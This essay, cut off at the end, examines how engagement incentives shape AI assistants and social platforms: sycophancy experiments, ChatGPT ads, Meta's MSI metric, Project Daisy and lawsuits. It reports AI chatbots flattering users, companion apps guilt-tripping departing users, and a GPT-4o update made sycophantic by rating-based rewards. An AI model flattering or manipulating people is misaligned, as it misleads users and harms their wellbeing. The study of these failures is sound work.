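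A product team whose bonuses depend on the return rate has a similar reason to neglect wellbeing. The sample sizes above show why adding a bonus for wellbeing would work badly. When a harm is rare, a team's quarterly score depends largely on luck, and Holmström and Milgrom's analysis implies that employers should attach weaker rewards to noisier measures. Their theory favors weakening the bonus for growth instead, but companies competing for users are unlikely to find that attractive. The theory also leaves out a good deal, since people who work on safety often care about users whatever their bonus depends on.

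### When people's choices differ from what they want

Weakening the bonuses would not solve the problem if the company misunderstood what users want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a platform that sincerely tries to make its users happy but can still fail, because it infers what they want from what they do. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

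Users in their model have an impulsive side, "system 1", and a considered side, "system 2", whose preferences count as what the user really wants. A user goes through a stream of posts or videos. After each item, there is a probability q that system 2 still wants more. There is also a probability p that the item appeals to system 1, in which case the user moves straight on to the next item without making a decision. Once system 2 has had enough, further items are worthless, but the session continues until one of them fails to trigger the impulse. The expected number of items is

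1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

where the first term counts the items that the user wanted and the second counts the surplus.

For example, suppose the user gains 1.5 from each wanted item and loses 1 for the time spent on any item. The platform begins with q at 0.9 and p at 0.5, then tries two updates. One improves the content, raising q to about 0.92, and the other makes the stream more compulsive, raising p to 0.8.

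| Version | Wanted items | Surplus items | Session length | Net benefit to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| Better content | 13 | 1 | 14 | 5.5 |
| More compulsive | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |

In an A/B test of session length, the two updates would score equally well, although one helps users and the other removes three-quarters of the benefit. If the platform keeps raising p, sessions lengthen to almost 15 items, and its engagement data keep improving until the user leaves. Beyond that length, a visit does the user more harm than good, and because system 2 foresees this, the user stops visiting altogether, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey".

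The model fits assistants less well than feeds. Videos can autoplay, but a person has to type something to continue a chat, and many conversations end because the task is finished. The nearest equivalent to autoplay may be a reply that ends with a question. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* found one in OpenAI's published example of how ChatGPT should respond to someone who prefers it to people. The reply gently recommends human company, then asks what makes talking to ChatGPT feel better. The columnist, whose partner works at Anthropic, saw this as a request for a compliment. A therapist might ask a similar question to understand why the person is lonely, and the wording alone isn't enough to tell which effect it has. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even a small amount of data beyond engagement can help a platform distinguish the two kinds of use.

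### People prefer assistants that agree with them

Experiments on sycophancy provide some evidence about the correlation. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or validate users even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 language models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

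The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic assistant. Those who used the sycophantic assistant were afterwards about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

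Across the experiments, people nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted the sycophantic assistant 6% to 9% more. They also rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher in both the live experiment and one of the imagined disputes. A company that chose between the two versions by user ratings would have released the one that made people less willing to apologise.

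However, the experiments compared the sycophantic assistant with a harsh one. In an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the researchers say they instructed the non-sycophantic assistant to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the preference for flattery may therefore be a dislike of being scolded. The experiments had no neutral version because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. They also measured whether people intended to return, which may overstate how many would.

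*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people talked to three unlabelled assistants and chose which they would most like to continue with. One assistant was sycophantic, one was neutral and one challenged their views. About 55% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging assistant more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

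In a longer experiment with 1,364 people, some participants discussed personal matters with one of these assistants every other day for three weeks. After each conversation, those with the sycophantic assistant reported feeling more understood and being helped more than those with the neutral one. But over the three weeks they were less satisfied with their interactions with real people, scoring 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, though they did not spend less time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the effect was linked to how close the assistant came to friends and family in making people feel understood. The gap was 0.56 points for the neutral assistant and 0.13 for the sycophantic one.

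The effect is small, and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory, so the result needs replication. It is still the clearest example of why chat ratings are a poor proxy for wellbeing. Participants rated the sycophantic assistant higher at the end of each chat, when a company could have collected their ratings, and the harm appeared only when the researchers asked about the rest of their lives. OpenAI used a similar signal, thumbs-up ratings, in training GPT-4o.

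These experiments support a negative correlation, but they cover only updates that make an assistant more agreeable in conversations about personal matters. The correlation may well be positive for other updates, such as those that make it better at spreadsheets.

### What each revenue model rewards

How much a company gains from extra use depends on who pays and for what. Under a flat subscription, each extra reply costs the company money, but a cancellation usually costs it more. Suppose subscribers pay $20 a month and their use costs the company $6. If 5% cancel each month, the average subscriber stays for 20 months and brings in $280 after computing costs. If a new feature makes people chat more, adding $1 to the monthly cost, but also reduces cancellations to 4%, the average subscriber stays for 25 months and brings in $325.

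The company gains $45 per subscriber whether the feature made the assistant more useful or made people feel guilty about leaving. Subscriptions give the company a reason to make the assistant hard to give up, even though its ideal subscriber might be someone who pays every month and rarely visits.

Payment per use links income to quantity most directly, because the company charges for every message. Most buyers are businesses and developers who use an AI company's models in their own products. They watch their bills, and a bank that pays for a customer-service chatbot has good reason to want short conversations. The link is more worrying when the buyer runs a companion app, because the AI company then earns more as the app's users talk more, and it may know very little about them.

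Free users generate no direct revenue unless the company shows them ads or persuades them to upgrade. The newsletter article *ChatGPT Shows Ads* cites a reported 35 million paying subscribers among ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in October 2025, or about 4%. When the other 96% used ChatGPT more, the company's costs rose, and at best it could hope they would subscribe later.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

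Advertising lets OpenAI earn money from people who will never subscribe. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), published in January, announced ads for the free version and for ChatGPT Go, a subscription that costs $8 a month in the United States. Testing began on 9 February. OpenAI says ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year by 31 August. EconoTimes reports that the rate had doubled even before a holiday spike took it to $3 billion. The Information reports that the number of advertisers grew from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October. Even the holiday rate is at most about $3 a year per weekly user, so OpenAI has plenty of room to increase its ad revenue per user.

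OpenAI set limits before testing ads in ChatGPT. Ads are labeled and appear below the answer, and advertisers can't see conversations. OpenAI said that during the test it would show no ads to users who say they are under 18 or whom it predicts to be under 18, and none near topics such as health, mental health or politics. It also promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that OpenAI selects ads in a separate system, so a failure there does not delay the reply.

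This separation makes it less likely that ChatGPT will recommend a hot sauce because somebody paid for the recommendation. But as NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* points out, users can't audit whether OpenAI has subtly altered the answers, because they have no access to the training data or fine-tuning process. Separation also doesn't remove the incentive to increase use, since OpenAI could keep every answer free of commercial influence and still earn more if people consulted ChatGPT more often.

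In its January principles, OpenAI pledged not to optimise for time spent and to put trust and user experience ahead of revenue, but the principles do not mention return visits or the number of messages. When OpenAI began the test in February, its announcement kept the heading "Long-term value", but the text beneath it was about making ads relevant and did not mention time spent. OpenAI also said in the announcement that the test put the January principles into practice, so the omission does not withdraw the pledge, though OpenAI would do better to repeat it in the same words if it means to keep it for years.

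The way advertisers pay may weaken the incentive to encourage emotional reliance. By August, most campaigns bid for clicks or for outcomes such as a purchase. Someone comparing tents is worth far more to these advertisers than someone talking about loneliness late at night, and OpenAI's exclusions are supposed to keep ads out of the second conversation. But ChatGPT can use past chats to choose ads if the user's settings allow it, so a person who confides in it every night may be easier to advertise to in later conversations.

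The economist and poet Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI on the day that testing began, after two years as a researcher there. Her work included guiding safety policies and shaping how the company built and priced its models (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In her New York Times essay, reprinted by DT Next as *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit*, she argues that OpenAI won't keep to its own limits once its revenue depends on breaking them, and that Facebook gradually abandoned its promises to users under the same pressure. She doesn't object to advertising itself, and accepts that ad revenue can help keep powerful AI available to people who can't pay for it.

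Hitzig also thinks the stakes are higher than they were at Facebook. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*, users have told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, and she warns that advertising based on these disclosures could manipulate them. Part of her argument is a prediction, and nothing OpenAI has published about its ads shows that it has come true. She also suggests that the erosion may already have begun, citing reports that the company optimises for daily active users, probably by making the model more flattering. Those reports cover a period before ChatGPT carried ads, which suggests that a company can face pressure to increase engagement even without advertising.

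Anthropic decided against advertising altogether. Its *Claude is a space to think* argues that even clearly separated ads would give the company an incentive to make people use Claude longer and more often, even though the most useful conversation may be a short one. It grants that more transparent or opt-in ads might avoid some of these problems, but says that advertising incentives tend to expand once introduced.

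Lange argues that AI developers owe their users the kind of loyalty that trustees owe, and borrows from the law a distinction between eliminating a conflict of interest and neutralising it. Anthropic has eliminated the conflict that comes from ads, while OpenAI is trying to neutralise it with rules. Eliminating it is safer, because users don't have to trust that the rules will hold. But Anthropic sells subscriptions, so it still benefits when people find Claude hard to leave.

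### Companion apps

Companion apps come close to selling the attachment that another company might count as a problem. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues tested how these apps respond when a user tries to leave. A GPT model played the user and, after four exchanges, said goodbye with a line such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each of six apps, including Character.AI, Talkie and PolyBuzz.

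Coders sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. Some replies implied that the chatbot would be hurt if the user left, some pressed the user with questions, and some ignored the goodbye. Flourish, an app designed for wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies, so a companion app does not have to use these tactics. In further experiments, manipulative replies kept people talking after they had said goodbye, mostly out of curiosity or anger. These replies also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app.

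The study does not show that anyone designed these replies. A chatbot may learn clinging farewells from romantic fiction, or from users who enjoy them in role-play. But the origin matters less if the company then chooses between versions of the chatbot by session length. Clinging versions would have longer sessions, so the company would keep the behaviour without anyone having asked for it.

### Whether trust and retention protect users

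The opposing view is that these pressures correct themselves, because a company that harms its users will eventually lose them. This view has some support. The users in Kleinberg and colleagues' model leave once a platform does them more harm than good, and people in the companion-app experiments expressed a similar intention. Facebook's long experiment with sending fewer notifications reduced visits at first but later increased them, which suggests that short tests can understate the benefits of restraint.

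Trust can also be a selling point. Anthropic advertised its refusal of ads in a Super Bowl campaign with the tagline "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude" (Forrester, *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, 2026). Starting to carry ads after that would be embarrassing. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) argues more broadly that systems which damage wellbeing erode the value they exist to create, citing evidence that wellbeing goes along with higher productivity and better organisational performance. This gives employers a good reason to care which assistant their staff use, but it gives sellers a reason to protect wellbeing only if employers can tell which assistants damage it.

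Retention is a poor protection against rare, serious harm because the harm affects too few people to change retention much. If 0.15% of users were emotionally attached to an assistant and all of them left, an update that raised the return rate from 60% to 61% would more than make up for the loss. Attached users are also probably the last to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that people foresee their own behaviour and stay away when a visit will harm them, but someone who depends on an assistant may foresee the harm and open the app anyway.

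Trust has a different weakness as a metric, because sycophancy increases it. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted the flattering assistant more, and often described it as objective, fair or honest. A company that judged an update by surveying user trust could therefore see the score improve as its assistant became more sycophantic. OpenAI calls trust its "North Star" and reports that its trust measures have stayed strong as advertising has expanded. Unless those measures distinguish deserved trust from trust produced by flattery, a high score is only weak evidence that users are well served.

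The long-run argument is most convincing for mild harms that many people notice and resent, such as constant notifications, because users know what is annoying them and can leave fairly easily. But a user who has slowly lost touch with friends may never connect this with the assistant, and may even rate it highly. That kind of harm affects the company mainly through lawsuits, regulation and bad publicity, and only if someone outside the company finds out.

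## What social platforms did with their wellbeing metrics

Outsiders know how platforms used their wellbeing metrics mainly because of leaks and lawsuits. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission thousands of pages of internal documents, and lawsuits by states and school districts later made more documents public. Nearly all of this material concerns Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns. The record is detailed, but other companies may have behaved better or worse.

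### Meaningful social interactions

Throughout 2017, Facebook users commented, liked and reshared less, and their original posts continued a long decline. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz describe internal memos in which staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. Staff never fully explained the decline but came to suspect that video and other professional content contributed to it.

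In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed, the site's main stream of posts, would favour interaction among friends and family. He cited research finding that passively watching video was worse for wellbeing than interacting with people. He presented the change as a sacrifice, saying he expected time on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall. The company said much less in public about the drop in comments. In an internal training video, an employee said that Facebook had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies, and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. These motives are compatible, and a company can improve its product with mixed motives if it has a way to measure improvement. Facebook used a new metric called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

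Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that Facebook built the first version in little more than a month. The company surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who responded than how, and many put little value on having their posts reshared. Staff also examined experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. The weights therefore partly reflected what kept people posting, which is a form of engagement.

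Facebook arranged the News Feed to encourage as many points as possible from users' interactions. In the first half of 2018, a like was worth 1 point, a reaction such as a heart or an angry face was worth 5, a reshare without added text was also worth 5, and a comment of roughly five or more different words was worth 30. Facebook could then multiply the points by a figure for how close the users were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group or 0.3 for strangers.

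Suppose 146 of a user's friends respond to a photo of the user's father coming home from hospital, and 146 strangers respond to a rant about immigration. The example assumes a multiplier of 1 for friends.

| | Points each | Hospital photo | Immigration rant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 120 likes = 120 | 40 likes = 40 |
| Reactions | 5 | 20 hearts = 100 | 56 angry faces = 280 |
| Longer comments | 30 | 6 comments = 180 | 50 comments = 1,500 |
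| Total | | 400 | 1,820 |
| Closeness multiplier | | 1 | 0.3 |
| Score | | 400 | 546 |

The rant scores more than a third higher, even though interactions from strangers count for much less. Most of its points come from comments, and a long insult scores the same as a long message of sympathy. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the non-profit Data & Society, told CNN that the documents did not mention any survey about what the posts or comments contained.

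Zuckerberg had cited research on people's wellbeing, but Facebook measured wellbeing by counting their clicks and comments, which is a fairly clear case of redefinition. The count is a reasonable proxy when friends are discussing a new baby, but a bad one when strangers are arguing about politics, which can produce far more comments.

In tests in August 2018, time on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly rose. Metz cites a later internal note in which time spent looking at the News Feed rose during 2018, so the two accounts may rely on different measures. The change had some benefits, since users found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users that summer, many said the quality of their feeds had declined.

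Facebook's response when MSI conflicted with growth is more revealing than the formula. In April 2018 staff found that relying on MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India. By the end of September the company was using a mixture of MSI and video in 11 countries, although Zuckerberg had singled out passive viewing as bad for wellbeing. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI "was no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions". Judging MSI by its effect on sessions suggests that the team saw it as a way to increase usage rather than as a measure of welfare.

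### Anger and the later changes to the formula

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were spreading best. BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of the year, so it had its own reasons to object. But a Facebook researcher looked at 13 other popular publishers and websites and found the same pattern: links that attracted more negative comments also got more clicks.

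Political parties in several European countries told Facebook's researchers that the change had pushed them towards attacks. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had shifted its posts from 50% to 80% negative. Parties have an interest in blaming Facebook for their own behaviour, and nobody ran an experiment to test their claim, but their account fits the incentives in the formula.

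Facebook's staff proposed several repairs, including a reduction in "downstream MSI", a boost for posts likely to draw comments or shares as they passed along a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing this boost for civic and health information helped limit false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending it to other subjects. After briefing Zuckerberg in April 2020, she wrote that he was open to a test, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Two years after introducing MSI in the name of wellbeing, Facebook was using it to protect engagement from a safety measure.

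Facebook improved the formula. In December 2019 all reactions still carried the same weight, but during 2020 the company reduced the angry reaction to 1.5 points and then planned to cut it to zero from about October. It also planned to stop counting deleted comments and single-character comments. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) lists a further plan to exclude bullying and posts that beg for engagement. Reputation influenced at least one of these choices. According to a July 2020 proposal, staff asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 points for anger would be "more externally defendable".

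If angry reactions earned no points, the immigration rant's score would fall from 546 to 462, which is still higher than the hospital photo's. To reverse the order, Facebook would have to change how it treated comments. Comments contributed far more to engagement, and Facebook had set out to revive them.

Facebook's spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was not a "sea change", because the company had already taken likes, comments and shares into account. She said a significant amount of research had led to MSI and that Facebook had run three tests on some users before launch. Another spokesman, Andy Stone, pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before platforms like Facebook existed. The company also objected to the use of the leaked documents in general, complaining that a "curated selection" from millions of documents could not support fair conclusions (Ortutay, 2021,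 *Facebook internal documents show a company struggling to protect users*).

That objection is partly right. Haugen chose which documents to copy, so they can't show how often Facebook put users first. The objection is weaker against the history of MSI, which rests on a formula, dated test results and a memo about a particular meeting. Facebook could answer that history by publishing the documents that supply the missing context.

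### Project Daisy

Instagram's Project Daisy, announced in November 2019, was an attempt to make teenagers less anxious about how many likes their posts received. In the version Instagram tested, people could see the number of likes on their own posts but not on anyone else's. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, reconstructs the project from Haugen's documents. Internally, staff also wanted the project to signal that the company "cares about wellbeing" and to improve its reputation.

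Hiding the counts reduced several commercial metrics on Instagram. The ranges below are margins of error, and a change smaller than its margin could easily be due to chance.

| Metric | All users | Teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −1.0% (± 0.9) | not given |
| Ad clicks | −0.92% (± 0.30) | not given |
| Daily users | −0.09% (± 0.07) | +0.02% (± 0.16) |
| Time in the app | −0.29% (± 0.24) | −0.19% (± 0.49) |
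| Likes | −1.16% (± 0.32) | −1.04% (± 0.40) |
| Comments | −2.13% (± 0.70) | −2.67% (± 1.03) |

A 1% loss of revenue is $100 million a year for every $10 billion. Teenagers, whom Daisy was meant to help, liked and commented less but showed no clear change in how often or how long they used Instagram.

Instagram also surveyed around 2,700 younger users in each group. These are their average answers in the seventh week, apparently on a five-point scale.

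| Question | Counts visible | Counts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| How good did you feel looking at your feed? | 3.52 | 3.51 |
| How much did you care about your number of likes? | 2.92 | 2.80 |
| How often did you compare your likes with other people's? | 2.64 | 2.44 |
| How easy was it to see which posts were popular? | 3.51 | 3.34 |
| Would hiding counts make Instagram better for you? | 3.12 | 3.30 |

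The case study's tables support a narrower claim than its conclusion that Daisy had positive effects on teenagers' wellbeing. Younger users cared and compared a little less, but did not feel any better when looking at their feeds. Those who had tried hidden counts liked the idea somewhat more. Older users felt very slightly worse in the third week, and the difference had faded by the seventh.

Instagram's researchers seem to have read the results similarly. They tentatively recommended a launch but called the case for it "a judgment call", and cited the enthusiasm of policymakers, the press and academics as a reason to go ahead. They recommended dropping the project on Facebook, where they had tested it only in Australia, because likes were "not a top concern" for people there. The case study criticises this decision because teenagers responded similarly on both platforms. Its tables don't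 really support this, since younger Facebook users with hidden counts rated the idea 2.94, compared with 3.20 among those who could still see them.

The company planned to launch Daisy on Instagram in March 2020 but held back. In a follow-up document, staff considered either launching it with adjustments or blocking it for missing commercial targets, including revenue. It was released in May 2021 as a setting users had to turn on. Instagram said some people had found hidden counts beneficial and others had found them annoying.

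Making it optional to hide like counts removes much of what Daisy offered. One person in the tests was pleased that "I'll be the only one that will notice if it flopped", which is true only if nobody else can see the count. When hiding is optional, someone who hides the count on an unpopular post may draw attention to it. The case study doesn't describe any test of whether the optional version still reduced comparison.

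Daisy is weaker evidence of capture than it first appears. A rule like Spotify's requires a change to improve a success metric before release, and Daisy did not improve the most direct measure of wellbeing, so an honest company might have declined to launch it. The wellbeing results had little influence on the decision either way, which is a clearer problem. Staff leaned towards launching because outsiders would approve, and hesitated because it would cost money.

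### Launch decisions disclosed in lawsuits

The lawsuits describe proposals with better support inside the company, including a ban on filters that simulate cosmetic surgery. More than 30 US states alleged that Zuckerberg vetoed the ban despite concerns about girls' mental health (Los Angeles Times, 2023). According to the complaint, as summarised by the Washington State Attorney General's Office, Meta had consulted 21 independent experts, who found that the filters could severely affect both the people who used them and those who saw the images. Instagram's head of public policy told Zuckerberg that outside experts were "nearly unanimous on the harm here". Zuckerberg cancelled a meeting on the subject and called the concerns "paternalistic".

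According to the case study, several senior executives supported the proposed ban, including Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and Fidji Simo, who later moved to OpenAI. They apparently saw the harm, but one person could overrule them. Experienced staff at an AI company may be unable to protect a wellbeing metric for the same reason.

The word "paternalistic" is partly fair, since adults may use such a filter as a joke and expert opinion is weaker evidence than an experiment. But neither point does much to justify offering the filters to 13-year-olds, and the company could have run the experiment. Meta (2026) says it already had a policy of blocking teenagers from using cosmetic surgery filters before it agreed to further restrictions in August.

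Another proposal was to make teenagers' accounts private by default, so that strangers could not see or approach them so easily. The news aggregator AllMind AI describes a plaintiffs' brief that cites internal estimates of the effects. Private accounts could have prevented 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day, but Instagram could also have lost about 1.5 million monthly teenage users. If these secondhand figures from one side of a lawsuit are roughly right, Meta knew about both the harm and the users it might lose by reducing it.

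Meta responds that it did act. *Beyond the Headlines* (Meta, 2026) points out that in 2021 the company announced that new Instagram accounts would be private by default for under-16s in the United States and under-18s in some other countries. The change was substantial, though at first it left out 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States.

In Lieff Cabraser's *Plaintiffs' Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), school districts suing Meta and other platforms quote Mosseri as saying that Zuckerberg was "suggesting that teen time spent be our top goal in 2017". According to the brief, staff rushed to release Facebook Live, a video broadcasting service, in 2016, and Zuckerberg warned them that notifying parents and teachers "will probably ruin the product from the start". A former research scientist testified that a colleague could not get approval to stop showing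 new mothers ads that made them feel bad about their bodies, because people would have clicked on fewer ads.

The most useful example for studying metrics is Reels, Instagram's short-video feature. According to an internal presentation, Reels had more than 100 product launches in the first half of 2021, 17 of which made it less safe. A witness testified that Meta did not test how these launches might interact and saw only later that their cumulative effect had harmed safety. Meta could have measured the total effect by keeping a small group of users on the January version until June.

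Lawyers chose these quotations to win a case, and a damning line can look milder in the full transcript. Mosseri defended Meta's record when he testified in August 2026, and the company says teen mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app" (Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026)).

### What the courts decided in 2026

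Two juries found against Meta in March. *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children* (Lee, 2026) reports that one of them, in New Mexico, decided that the company had harmed children's mental health and broken state consumer protection law. The jurors set a penalty of $375 million. In August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, mostly for treatment services for young people (Associated Press, *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*, 2026).

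A day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by one user. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, of which Meta owes $2.1 million (Mealey's, *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube*, 2026). In May, Meta settled the first of the school districts' cases before trial (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Sidesteps School Social Media Lawsuit*, 2026). It appealed the Los Angeles verdict in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

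The largest case also ended in a settlement, which cut short a federal trial in Oakland in its second week, before Zuckerberg was due to testify (Ortutay's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026)). The deal also ended a trial in Tennessee. Florida did not join because its attorney general thought the terms were too weak (ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026)). The verdicts and settlements don't establish that every allegation about a launch decision is true, and the Oakland jury never weighed the evidence.

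The settlement does revive several of the proposals described above. *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists private accounts by default for teenagers, a ban on filters that mimic cosmetic surgery, and an end to like counts on teenagers' own posts. Meta says it will also hide like counts on other people's posts by default. In effect, states obtained a stronger version of Project Daisy for teenagers than Instagram had chosen to launch, more than six years after the company tested it. The terms still needed court approval when the parties announced them.

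Meta will pay about $18 billion over ten years if every condition is met. That is around $1.8 billion a year, or 0.9% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion, close to the share of revenue that hiding likes cost Instagram in its test. The privacy group EPIC points out that about 30% of the money depends on TikTok and YouTube accepting similar restrictions and making payments of their own. Kopp (2026), of the Center for Digital Democracy, argues that the settlement changes the features of Meta's platforms but not the advertising business that gave it a reason to build them. That seems right, but a company can follow rules that go against its incentives. The settlement's weakness is that its restrictions won't cover the next feature Meta builds.

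### When Facebook let usage fall

Facebook sometimes accepted lower usage. At the end of January 2018, Zuckerberg told investors that the company had begun showing fewer viral videos in the previous quarter, and that its changes had reduced time on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day. That is about two minutes for each of its 1.4 billion daily users. A company that cared only about time spent would not have made these changes, or at least would not have announced the reduction to its shareholders.

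The 50 million hours were a smaller sacrifice than they sound, however. Facebook's revenue in that quarter was still 47% higher than a year earlier. Staff also suspected that video was contributing to the fall in comments, so less video might help restore the activity that Facebook feared losing. Mosseri, who ran the News Feed at the time, said the company had been "slightly overvaluing" time and undervaluing interactions. Facebook accepted a fall in one engagement metric partly to protect others. It also published no evidence that people were better off for watching less, so outsiders cannot tell how much the change improved wellbeing, if at all.

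OpenAI has made a similar choice by rejecting time spent as a goal while tracking whether people return. Facebook's experience suggests that this deserves only limited credit. In the August 2018 tests of MSI, time spent fell while daily users rose, so a company can sincerely give up the first as a goal and still pursue the second as hard as ever.

The experiment with notifications is more encouraging. Facebook's data analysts later described a test that sent some users only the few notifications most likely to interest them. These users visited less at first, but the company kept the test running. Over time, their visits rose above the starting level and their satisfaction improved.

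This is probably because people learn how useful notifications tend to be. Take a hypothetical user who gets ten notifications a day and opens one in ten, which makes one visit. If Facebook cuts the number to three, the user at first opens 0.3 a day. But if those three are usually interesting, the user may learn to open 40% of them, which makes 1.2 visits. A two-week test would show a 70% drop in visits, while a longer one would show a 20% gain. Any change that works by earning trust will tend to look worse in a short test than it really is.

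A recovery in visits doesn't prove that users benefited, either. The Lieff Cabraser brief cites internal research in which two-thirds of teenagers with problematic late-night use of Instagram started a session from a notification. More tempting notifications late at night would be worse for them. Judging by the satisfaction scores, most people in the experiment were probably better off, though satisfaction is only a proxy for wellbeing.

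### Why some changes survived

Facebook kept the notification change because the experiment ran long enough; it would have rejected the change on the early results. Daisy may have suffered from shorter measurements. Instagram surveyed users in the third and seventh weeks and measured some of the effects on advertising over only two weeks in December. After a few months, hidden counts might have made people more willing to post, or the loss of revenue might have grown. A longer test would not have changed the outcome for the ban on surgery filters, which Zuckerberg rejected on principle, or for private accounts, where the expected loss of users was probably real and lasting.

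Public pressure doesn't explain the difference well, because Facebook was under heavy criticism throughout the period, both when it cut viral video and when it turned Daisy into an optional setting. Pressure seems to have made Facebook more likely to take visible steps, but to have had little effect on whether those steps worked. The terms of the 2026 settlement suggest that pressure had more effect when it came with a court case.

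Wellbeing changes at Facebook almost required the chief executive's support. Zuckerberg announced the video cut himself, limited the repair to downstream MSI and vetoed the filter ban against the advice of several executives. The *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* quotes a former Facebook employee as saying that nothing with Daisy's implications for ad revenue would pass without senior approval, "namely Mark". The chief executive of such a company can consider a wellbeing metric and still decide not to act on it.

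The size of a loss also mattered, but less than which metric fell. Facebook accepted the video cut, which reduced use by two minutes a day per person, but hesitated over Daisy, which reduced time on Instagram by a far smaller amount, 0.29%. The video cut fitted a plan to revive comments and keep people coming back, while Daisy reduced comments, daily use and revenue. Sending fewer notifications eventually increased visits. So in both contrary cases, the video cut and the notifications, Facebook either had reason to think that restraint would help the business or discovered that it did.

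Meta's 2021 decision to make new accounts private for under-16s is the closest thing to an exception. If the estimate in the plaintiffs' brief is sound, Meta had reason to expect a lasting loss of teenage users and still made the change for some teenagers. But it did so after years of criticism over child safety, and in the year that Haugen's documents reached the press, so the decision is uncertain evidence that a company would accept such a loss because of a wellbeing metric alone.

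## Launch decisions at AI companies

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulses. OpenAI published its own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a week after the release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later investigated the episode for The New York Times and interviewed more than 40 current and former employees.

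OpenAI promised in its review that behaviour problems could block future launches. It has since published emotional reliance scores for many of its models, so outsiders can see part of how it responds when a score gets worse.

### How the update became sycophantic

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes how the model behaves.

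The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people sometimes prefer a reply because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In an invented example, a user asks whether to leave a secure job to sell candles, and the model can write a candid reply or a flattering one. The candid reply scores 6 on the primary signal and 4 on the thumbs signal, while the flattering reply scores 5 and 8. The total score is a weighted average of the two signals.

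| Weight on thumbs ratings | Candid reply | Flattering reply | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
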